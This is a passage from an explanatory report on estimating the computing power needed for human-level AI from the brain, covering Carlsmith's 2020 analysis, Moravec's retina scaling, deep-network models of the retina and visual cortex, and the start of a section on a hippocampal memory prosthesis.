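# Estimating the computing power needed for human-level AI from models of brain circuits and neural prostheses

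## What a brain-based estimate of computing power claims

A brain-based estimate of computing power is a figure for how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to perform the mental tasks that a human brain performs. An estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann appeared in print in 1958, and computer scientists, physicists and philosophers have offered many since. Published estimates range from about a trillion (10^12) operations per second to more than 10^40, the highest being for a simulation that follows single molecules.

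Much of the interest in these estimates comes from people who want to predict when machines will match human ability. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up an estimate for the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both used the rising speed of computers to predict when they would match an estimate for the brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examined what anyone could reasonably conclude about the brain figure itself. Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst with a background in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI and so wanted a view on when such AI might arrive. Some of the arguments that prompted the project came from Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic.

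### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in signalling, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of dendrites that mostly receive signals, and one long axon that carries signals away. The axon splits into branches, and each branch ends just short of another cell, usually at one of its dendrites, at a junction called a synapse. The brain has between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses, or about 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

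A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms in and out. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. Neurons are silent most of the time. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, said in Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013) that they are typically quiet for long periods and then fire a pulse, or a burst of them, in response to signals from other neurons. A neuron's firing decision is the process by which its inputs determine whether and when it spikes.

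A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Calcium enters the tip of the axon and can trigger the release of neurotransmitter, a chemical that drifts across a gap of about 20 nanometres and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors then change that neuron's voltage, bringing it closer to firing at some synapses and further from firing at others. Modellers often represent all of this chemistry with a single number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which gives the expected size and direction of the voltage change. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes, called synaptic plasticity, are one way the brain learns.

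This textbook account is incomplete. Neurons also release chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, some pass current directly to their neighbours, and some non-neuronal cells seem to process information too.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and two kinds of cost

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP measures a total amount of arithmetic and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a rate, like miles and miles per hour. Writers on AI often confuse the two.

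The numbers are so large that this report writes them as powers of ten, so 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. In an estimate of "1e13 to 1e17", the high end is ten thousand times the low end. For scale, in 2020 a V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000, performed up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4e17 FLOP/s.

The computing power needed to run a finished AI model in real time is measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total FLOP needed to produce the model before anyone uses it, and it can be far larger than the computation needed to run the model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played nearly five million games against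 itself during training.

Brain-based estimates concern the computation needed to run a human-level system. Forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's are open to the objection that a fast enough computer is of no use without the software, as both men recognised. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the main report, restates this objection in terms of machine learning. Engineers use training to turn computation and data into software they would not know how to write by hand, so a forecast that includes training compute begins to account for what it would take to produce the missing software. Training also consists largely of running the model repeatedly, so the compute it requires depends on the compute needed to run the model. Open Philanthropy wanted the brain figure for this reason, as Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was building a forecast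 of training requirements, the biological anchors model, that used brain FLOP/s as an input.

### Enough, the least possible, and "equivalent"

Carlsmith asks to what extent the brain provides evidence that a given number of FLOP/s, F, is enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. A task here is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it, and reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review of average quality. The deadlines matter because F is a rate, and a machine with a hundredth of the speed might produce the same code but take about four days.

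The question excludes any part of consciousness or moral standing that goes beyond turning inputs into outputs. Where a task needs a body as well as a brain, only the brain's part counts. The standard is a generic human brain, so F need not cover a brain with every human skill at its peak at once. The computer also need not work as the brain does. Carlsmith calls any model that performs the brain's tasks, by whatever means, a "task-functional model". He assumes without argument that an ordinary, non-quantum computer could in principle run one, though a few philosophers and scientists deny this.

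He uses an analogy to explain what sort of answer to expect. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge over its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. The river already has one bridge. If that bridge is brick, someone can count its bricks, and if there are 100,000, then 100,000 is enough. The minimum could be far lower, since the old builders may have been wasteful and nobody has worked out the theory of efficient bridges. If the old bridge is steel, the town can still try to find out how many bricks would do the same job as a given quantity of steel, which again gives a number that is enough.

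A brain-based estimate can show that some amount of computing power is enough to perform the brain's tasks, but it can't determine the minimum. Carlsmith notes that the minimum could be lower than every figure he discusses, because the brain is only one example of a system that performs these tasks. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and takes up most of the brain's resources. If he is right, data about the brain are more direct evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

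Now ask how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge. The question has no answer until the person asking explains what the comparison is for. People nonetheless talk about brains in this way all the time. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the brain's computational power as the number of operations per unit time that a typical adult brain performs, much as one might describe a chip. Carlsmith went looking for an agreed meaning behind such talk and came away thinking there probably isn't one. He sorts the candidates into four groups:

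1. The FLOP/s required to perform the tasks by any method whatever. This is the least possible figure again, and existing brains give only indirect evidence about it.
2. The FLOP/s required to perform the tasks in a way that resembles the brain's. Someone then has to decide how close the resemblance must be. Following every molecule is presumably too much. Dividing the work between two hemispheres as the brain does, and then using any shortcut at all inside each, is presumably too little. Carlsmith found no stopping point in between that was both principled and precise.
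3. The FLOP/s required by a system that some particular process could find or build, such as current training methods or a search that resembles evolution. His favourite in this group is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will actually use. It is the most relevant to forecasting, and to estimate it one has to predict what engineers and training runs will produce.
4. A rating borrowed from the way people describe computers, such as operations per second. The difficulty is what to count. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes across synapses, and either could serve as the "operation".

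Any such definition can be tested on a machine whose speed is already known. For a V100, it should give 1e14 FLOP/s. Definitions that require a faithful copy tend to fail this test, because simulating the chip transistor by transistor takes far more arithmetic than the chip itself performs. Carlsmith makes a related point about the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the game *Donkey Kong*. One could reproduce its transistors, reproduce its logic gates, or substitute a different design for the whole arithmetic unit. The game would play the same each time, but each approach would require a different number of FLOP/s. There seems to be no fact of the matter about which of these counts as playing the game the way the 6502 does.

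The definition Carlsmith finds most promising is the least FLOP/s that would cover any useful task a programmer of unlimited skill could *program* the brain to do. It passes the V100 check, but it is hard to say where programming a brain stops and rebuilding it begins. Carlsmith did not base his report on any of these definitions and settled for budgets that are big enough.

### Four methods and an overall judgement

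There are four broad ways to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI from the brain. The functional method starts with the computing power an existing artificial system uses to approximate the function of one part of the nervous system, then scales it up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling and learning in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The limit method sets an upper bound on the brain's computation, using its power use of about 20 watts and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. The communication method infers how much the brain computes from how much information it moves between its parts.

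Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. He estimated that the brain has 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events each second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. His personal estimates were that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. He warned that the software could be very hard to write.

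He gave a fuller probability distribution for a narrower quantity, the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed for a model of this type | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1e13 | about 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% |
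| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% |
| Above 1e21 | about 5% |

The first two rows add up to 45%, slightly less than the "more likely than not" he gives to the same 1e15 in his main conclusion. The two are consistent because the table is about a model that must copy the brain's layout, while the main conclusion is about any model that can do the same tasks, which could need less computing power. A reader who quotes "1e15" as the speed of the brain is mixing up these two questions and probably hasn't answered either one.

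Carlsmith describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, says that he is not a neuroscientist, and reports that there is no consensus on the question in neuroscience or elsewhere. He consulted more than 30 experts, and the documentation is unusually open. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* summarizes the main points that Marblestone, a Google DeepMind scientist, made in conversations and messages, mostly in 2019 and 2020. Marblestone also read a draft of the report. The experts were not a representative sample, since they were people who worked on relevant questions and were willing to talk, and some were recommended by others on the list. Carlsmith thought it plausible that this tilted the group towards lower estimates.

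The experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some started from simple neuron models that have had some success and wanted strong reasons to add detail, while others started from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted strong reasons to leave anything out. The evidence is too thin to change either group's view much. A working simulation of even one simple animal would show how much detail a model can leave out. But as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986.

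### Memory, bandwidth and architecture

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also has to store data and move it to the arithmetic units in time, or those units sit idle. Ten V100s together supply 1e15 FLOP/s, for about $100,000 at 2020 prices, but they might not be enough to run a human-level system, even if Carlsmith's estimate is right and the software is available. Carlsmith isolates the arithmetic by assuming that every other resource is adequate. He adds that these resources must not be absurdly abundant, because a machine with unlimited memory could store the answer to every possible input in a giant table and hardly compute at all.

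Ten V100 chips would be enough for the arithmetic, but storing the synaptic weights would take far more. If each weight takes about one byte, the brain's synapses fill 1e14 to 1e15 bytes. A V100 holds about 3e10 bytes, so storing the weights would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 chips.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a machine moves data, can also be a limit. If a V100's memory is full of weights and the model has to use each weight once every millisecond, at one FLOP per use, the chip must perform 3e13 FLOP/s, which is well within its capacity. But it would also have to read 3e13 bytes from memory each second, and Carlsmith estimates that it can read only about 1e12, so it would run some thirty times too slowly. If the model needs a weight only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less at the firing rates Carlsmith prefers, the required traffic drops to 3e10 bytes per second,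 which the chip can handle in theory. The chip's FLOP/s rating is the same in both cases. The brain also keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its computation, while a standard computer separates the two and has to move data between them.

The blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces Izhikevich's announcement that in 2005 he had simulated a network the size of the human brain, with 1e11 spiking neurons and almost 1e15 synapses. One second of simulated activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. The synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, about ten bytes per synapse, which was more than he could store. According to Carlsmith, he had the program regenerate the anatomy of the simulated brain at every time step instead. Acamedia, a website that describes the work, adds that the brain-sized version had no plasticity. This is consistent with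 regenerating the anatomy, because a program can recreate a connection from a fixed rule but must store any changes that experience makes to it.

This makes the run a poor guide to how much computing power the brain needs. The run took fifty days to simulate one second, about 4.3 million times slower than real time, so the same program would need about 3.5e17 processor cycles per second to run in real time. Izhikevich's own estimate, a million processors at 384 gigahertz, is nearly the same. But an unknown share of those cycles went to rebuilding connections that a machine with more memory would have looked up, and a processor cycle is not a FLOP. The network also did nothing that Carlsmith would count as a task. Izhikevich reported brain-like rhythms and moving clusters of active neurons.

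Later simulations had far more hardware, but memory was still a major limit. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) describes a run on IBM's Blue Gene with 147,456 processors and a gigabyte of memory for each, or about 15 bytes for each of the 10 trillion synapses simulated. The run covered a billion neurons, which is closer to 1% than 4.5% of the usual count for the whole brain. A simulation on Japan's K computer used about a petabyte of memory, which Medical Xpress (2013) equates to the memory of 250,000 home computers. R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018) reports that existing programs could represent about 1% of the brain's neurons, and that supercomputers with 10 to 100 times the performance would have added only a little to that. It describes an algorithm that fits a larger part of the brain into the same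 amount of memory.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, have since simulated up to 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. Each second of activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate, depending on the rhythm at which the network fired. But the network had only 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain and a twentieth of his highest.

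## Scaling up from a part of the brain that has been modelled

Izhikevich's brain-sized network performed no task. The functional method starts instead from a task that one part of the nervous system performs and a program can already do. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Researchers know what the part does.
2. A program does the same job about as well.
3. Researchers know how many operations per second the program needs.
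4. The part is representative, meaning that the rest of the brain would need about as many operations per neuron, per gram, or per some other unit.

If these are all true, multiplying the computing power the program uses by the ratio of the brain's size to the part's size gives an amount that is enough for the whole brain. Some writers divide by the part's share of the brain, which is the same calculation.

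The estimate will be too low if the program does only some of the brain part's job, and too high if it does more arithmetic than the job needs. Both premises can fail for the same program.

### Moravec's retina

The best-known use of the method starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It contains about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) uses the retina because it is easy to study and its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain. Moravec also worked on robot vision, so he knew how much computing similar operations took.

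On his account, each ganglion cell watches one patch of the image and reports differences in light across space or time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. So the retina's work comes to:

1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 1e9 instructions per second

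Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He wrote this as 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is far smaller than the other uncertainties here.

Scaling up the same estimate for the retina by number of neurons instead of volume gives a result a hundred times lower. The retina has about 1e8 neurons and the brain about 1e11, so the scaling factor is only 1,000 and the estimate for the brain falls to 1e12.

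Moravec's retina figure works out at ten instructions per second for each retinal neuron, while his brain figure works out at 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. He defended the difference by arguing that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. In his view, evolution can shrink neurons while using the same total energy and materials, so a given volume of tissue should do about the same amount of work however many cells it contains. Anders Sandberg, a researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, replied that the tissues differ too much in structure to compare fairly by volume, and preferred to count neurons. As far as I can tell from the exchange, neither had a way to measure who was right.

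Even the volume ratio is uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. At that size, the brain would be 30,000 times as large as the retina rather than 100,000. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar gives dimensions that come to 0.4 cubic centimetres, which makes the ratio about 4,000. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who used a broadly similar method in 1989, gave a range of 1e12 to 1e14 for the whole brain, which happens to span the gap between the estimates from the neuron count and from Moravec's volume ratio.

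Moravec tried to check his estimate independently using chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and in *Power and Presence* (1998) he added that hardly anyone else could. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency. If his brain figure were ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would seem about as plausible, so the match does little to support the estimate.

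Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". He also wrote that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do together.

### What else the retina does

Moravec's program detects edges and motion, but the retina does a good deal more. Carlsmith lists other computations neuroscientists have found there. The retina anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to huge changes in brightness, and suppresses its output while the eye jumps. Some of these may take little computing power to add. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Open Philanthropy that a simple model can capture how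 the retina adapts to light.

The variety of ganglion cells also suggests that there is more to copy. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025), a review of retinal modelling, cites at least 32 functional types in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque. Types that respond alike to simple patterns can respond differently to natural scenes. A single type can also serve several purposes. In the mouse, one type helps detect an approaching threat and also responds when the same image recurs after an eye movement.

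This makes it hard to know whether a program does everything that the modelled part of the brain does. For example, one circuit in the retina responds to the direction of motion. Experimenters found that certain inhibitory connections in it make no difference when a bar moves across a plain background, but that the circuit needs them to keep responding to direction when the background is noisy. Someone who tested a model only on plain backgrounds could leave out those connections and believe the model was complete.

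### Deep-network models of the retina

Since Moravec's estimate, neuroscientists have built models that predict when individual ganglion cells will fire. The classic version is the linear-nonlinear model:

r = φ(K · x)

Here x is the image, K is a filter that gives each point in the image a weight, and φ is a threshold that stops the predicted firing rate r from going below zero. This model needs very little arithmetic. It works for some simple stimuli but generalises poorly to natural scenes. According to Virgili and Marre, predicting responses to flashed photographs often takes two layers of such operations, and natural movies seem to need at least three. Deep neural networks, which stack many layers and learn their weights from data, have become the most successful class of model, although other kinds sometimes match them.

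Carlsmith based his newer retina estimates on two of these networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, where the reliability of the cells set a ceiling of about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells and a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It captured about 80% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in firing that a perfect model could predict from the stimulus.

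Carlsmith scaled each network up to a whole retina by estimating how many ganglion cells it could predict. The Maheswaranathan network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one cell. Nearly all of that computation is in early layers that many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only about 2.24e10 FLOP/s, or roughly 1e7 per cell. A million ganglion cells would then need 400 copies of the network, or about 1e13 FLOP/s. The Batty network needs about 1e5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or about 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was less sure how it would scale, so he counted one network per cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina.

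The tenfold gap between these two figures is therefore weak evidence about how the models differ. If Carlsmith had also assumed one Maheswaranathan network per cell, its retina figure would have been 2e16 FLOP/s, making the smaller of the two figures 200 times the other. He wrote that he was unsure how to choose the number of cells.

Both figures are still at least ten thousand times higher than Moravec's 1e9. Carlsmith scaled all three up to the brain in several ways:

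| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From Maheswaranathan's 1e13 | From Batty's 1e14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

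The estimates in the table range from 1e12 to 1e20, a factor of 100 million. The choice of scaling factor accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the computing power estimated for the retina accounts for the remaining factor of 100,000. The larger disagreement is therefore about the retina, the part of the brain that was supposed to be well understood.

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from a change in the task. Moravec asked how much computation it takes to detect edges and motion, while the newer models are built to reproduce the firing of particular cells. A program could give the rest of the brain everything it needs for seeing without matching each spike. Carlsmith found the gap of four or five orders of magnitude striking, and he doubted that the functions Moravec left out could explain it. He also pointed out that some image classifiers take about as much computation to run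 as the Maheswaranathan network. The classifiers take in roughly 150,000 numbers per image, compared with 2,500 for that network, and they presumably do some of the retina's work as well as identifying the object in the picture.

The newer models may also be larger than they need to be. Virgili and Marre explain that a flexible network can make the same predictions using many different sets of internal operations, so its structure need not resemble the retina's. They give the example of a deep network that correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond to a missing flash. Its builders analysed the network and suggested that the response arises where several types of one intermediate cell converge. Later work traced the correct timing of the response to a different kind of cell, whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. If researchers can analyse a network and draw the wrong conclusion about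 which cells matter, its size is a poor measure of how much computation the cells perform.

On the other hand, a full replica could need more computing power than these networks suggest, because they leave things out. The two that Carlsmith used handle small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes. They don't include adaptation to changing light, and they predict cells one at a time, so they may not capture how the cells vary together. Virgili and Marre report that generalisation can remain limited even when modellers try to prevent overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its training data. The best design is also still changing. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) reports better predictions from changing the networks' basic operation.

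### Whether the retina is typical

Even if we knew how much computing power it takes to replicate the retina, scaling up to the whole brain would depend on how closely the retina resembles the rest of it. Carlsmith notes that the retina is probably less plastic than the brain, so a replica might need much less computation for learning. The retina also has fewer connections between its neurons and less feedback, specialises in one set of tasks, and has to be transparent enough for light to reach the cells at the back.

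Not all of these differences imply that the brain needs more computation per neuron or per gram than the retina. Moravec argued that evolution has probably made the retina denser in computation than average nervous tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Meister did not think the retina was particularly simple compared with other circuits, since it probably has around a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. E.J. Chichilnisky, who also studies the retina, thought the difference in plasticity was probably one of degree. Carlsmith considered plasticity the most important difference on the list. A model of the retina probably can't show how much computation learning takes elsewhere in the brain.

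He concluded that the deep-network figures are weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, is more similar than the retina to the brain tissue relevant to human-level AI, because it learns from experience and is part of the cortex. Researchers can also compare it with deep networks, which can sort photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy.

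Some evidence suggests that the networks and the cortex work in similar ways. Units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex to process an image. Cadena and colleagues (2019) predicted the firing of V1 neurons in monkeys with a network trained to classify images, and captured 51.6% of the explainable variance. A network they trained directly on the neurons' responses captured 49.8%. Yamins and colleagues (2014) captured about half of the explainable variance in two later visual areas with a network trained to recognise objects.

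Half of the explainable variance is only a small share of the total variation in V1 activity. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, and the image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In those neurons, it accounted for about 28% on average. Capturing half of that 28% in half of the neurons comes to about 7% of the activity in V1, the same figure Carlsmith reaches in his own rough calculation. The rest might be noise, or it might serve functions unrelated to classifying pictures.

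The primary visual cortex (V1) seems to do more than process what the eye sees. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to images also carry signals about the animal's movements, and their response to the same image changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In humans, V1 fills in stages of a movement that the eye never saw. Several experts told Carlsmith that the traditional picture of the brain, in which each area has one job, is inaccurate. This is a problem for the whole method, because if areas don't have single jobs, nobody can say which part of the brain a program has replaced.

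Carlsmith made an estimate anyway, starting with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little arithmetic. It needs about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so running it at that rate would take 1e10 FLOP/s. He then needed figures for the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to this kind of task and for how much larger the classifier would have to be to match human vision properly, since classifiers fail in ways that people do not. For example, when Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested object detectors on photographs that controlled for common biases, performance dropped by 40 to 45%.

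| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Implied share of the brain's neurons | Extra cost to reach human level | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

In the middle row, for instance, a classifier that needs 100 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2 would use 1e12 FLOP/s. If that replaces between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, the whole brain would need between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s.

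Some of the factors for extra computation are better supported than others. The factor of ten is based on the optic nerve having about a million fibres, while the classifier takes in about 150,000 values. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation used by a larger model that coped better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith described the factor of 1,000 by writing that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air". The estimate also depends on the choice of task, because a network that finds and locates several objects in a picture, instead of naming the picture as a whole, can need 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

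His deeper worry was that the share of the cortex may not be a real quantity. He compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a guess that seems safe, such as "at least a millionth", can't be close to the true answer, because the question doesn't have one.

He still took the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low. A figure far above 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain would imply that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1% of V1, which he found hard to believe. This is probably the functional method's most useful result, though anyone who takes the wheelbarrow analogy seriously should discount it heavily.

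### A newer model of the mouse visual cortex

Models of the visual cortex have improved since Carlsmith wrote. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one large network on recordings from the visual cortices of many mice. The recordings were of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, in V1 and three neighbouring areas. The model's inputs are the video the mouse sees, the position of its eyes and its running.

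After training on natural videos, the model accurately predicted responses to other kinds of stimulus, such as noise patterns and fields of dots moving together. It also transferred to new mice with little further training. Earlier models generalised poorly in these ways. The researchers then applied the model to data from MICrONS, a project that mapped the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons there. The model predicted the cells' anatomical types, features of their dendrites, and connections between them.

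For the functional method, this strengthens the case that a program can reproduce the activity of a piece of cortex under varied conditions. The evidence that the program does the cortex's job is less direct, because it only predicts how neurons will fire, while a mouse uses that firing to find food, avoid predators and learn. The program also receives the animal's eye position and running as inputs, so it does not have to produce the behaviour that the visual cortex helps to guide.

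An estimate of computing power based on this model would have the same problem as one based on the retina networks. Since the model adapts to a new mouse with little training, many neurons can presumably share most of its arithmetic, so the computation per neuron would depend on how many neurons one chose to predict. One would then have to scale the estimate from the mouse to the human and from vision to the brain's other functions.

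### Hearing, movement and language

Kurzweil based one estimate on Lloyd Watts's functional simulations of parts of the human auditory system. Locating sounds took about 1e11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil put the regions that do this at about 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e14 for the whole brain. He also scaled up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and got 1e15 calculations per second.

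An estimate scaled up from the cerebellum could be badly wrong, depending on the scaling factor. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, but only about 10% of its mass. If a complete replica of the cerebellum needed a certain amount of computing power, the whole brain would need 1.25 times as much by neuron count and ten times as much by mass. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny cells with few synapses, so the computing power per neuron measured there could be far too low for the cortex.

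The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) estimated the brain's computing capacity by comparing it with deep learning systems that perform tasks people also do. Baidu's speech recognition system, DeepSpeech2, needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech as it arrives. Drexler supposed that a person uses more than a thousandth of the brain for the same task, which would put the capacity of the whole brain below 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation uses 1% of the brain, the whole brain's capacity is about 1e13 FLOP/s. From comparisons like these, Drexler argued that a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s probably exceeds the capacity of the human brain.

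These comparisons have an advantage over the retina, since speech and translation are much closer to what people mean by intelligence. But besides recognising the words, a listener works out what the speaker meant, whether it is true, and what to say next, and the brain may not do this work separately. If the 0.1% of the brain includes some of this extra work, the estimate is too low.

The result also depends on how well the chosen task suits the brain. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person a great many spikes but a computer only one FLOP. Moravec put human ability at general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. That figure is a poor basis for scaling up, because the brain did not evolve to do long multiplication. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a better test, since animals have always needed to spot food and predators. It is less clear how well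 translation suits the brain. Humans have had language for a long time, but most people find it difficult to translate a sentence every second.

### Why the mechanistic estimates got more weight

Carlsmith prefers the mechanistic estimates for the same reasons that the premises fail. Nobody knows how much computing power a full replica of the retina or the visual cortex would need, nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain in ways that could matter. The mechanistic method avoids some of these problems because it starts from counts of neurons and synapses for the whole brain, so it does not require an estimate of what share of the brain a program replaces.

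There is still a case for the functional method. Someone who applied the mechanistic method to a V100 chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle. With about 2e10 transistors and 1e9 cycles per second, that comes to 2e19 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Measuring how much useful arithmetic one part of the chip does and scaling up might give a much closer estimate.

The same could be true of the brain, if copying it at the level of neurons and synapses includes unnecessary detail. But the comparison makes the functional method look better than it is, because engineers know what a chip is for and can test whether a replacement does the same job, while nobody can yet run that test for most of the brain.

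## The hippocampal memory prosthesis: its model and its trials

Researchers have tried to run that test for one part of the brain. Theodore Berger and Dong Song, biomedical engineers at the University of Southern California (USC), have worked since about 2004 with Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler and others at Wake Forest on a device that stands in for part of the hippocampus. It records the spikes of neurons in one region, calculates the spikes the next region should produce, and stimulates that next region in that pattern.

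The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each side of the brain. The brain needs it to form new long-term memories, and damage there can permanently destroy that ability. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (Song, Harway and colleagues, 2014) traces the main route through it. Signals arrive from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and pass through the dentate gyrus, then CA3, then CA1, before leaving for the subiculum. Along the way, spike patterns that hold a short-term memory turn into patterns suitable for long-term storage. According to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), CA3 links the parts of an experience and completes a pattern from a fragment. CA1 combines the signals from CA3 with others that come directly from the entorhinal cortex.

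These are descriptions of roles, and nobody can yet state what the hippocampus does to a memory as a rule that a programmer could follow. Song and colleagues call the nature of the transformation "still largely unclear". They get around the problem by copying the signals. If the right spikes leave CA1, the rest of the brain should be able to use them, whether or not anyone understands what they mean. A cochlear implant is easier to design in this respect because its input is sound, which engineers can measure and interpret, while the hippocampal device has brain signals as both input and output.

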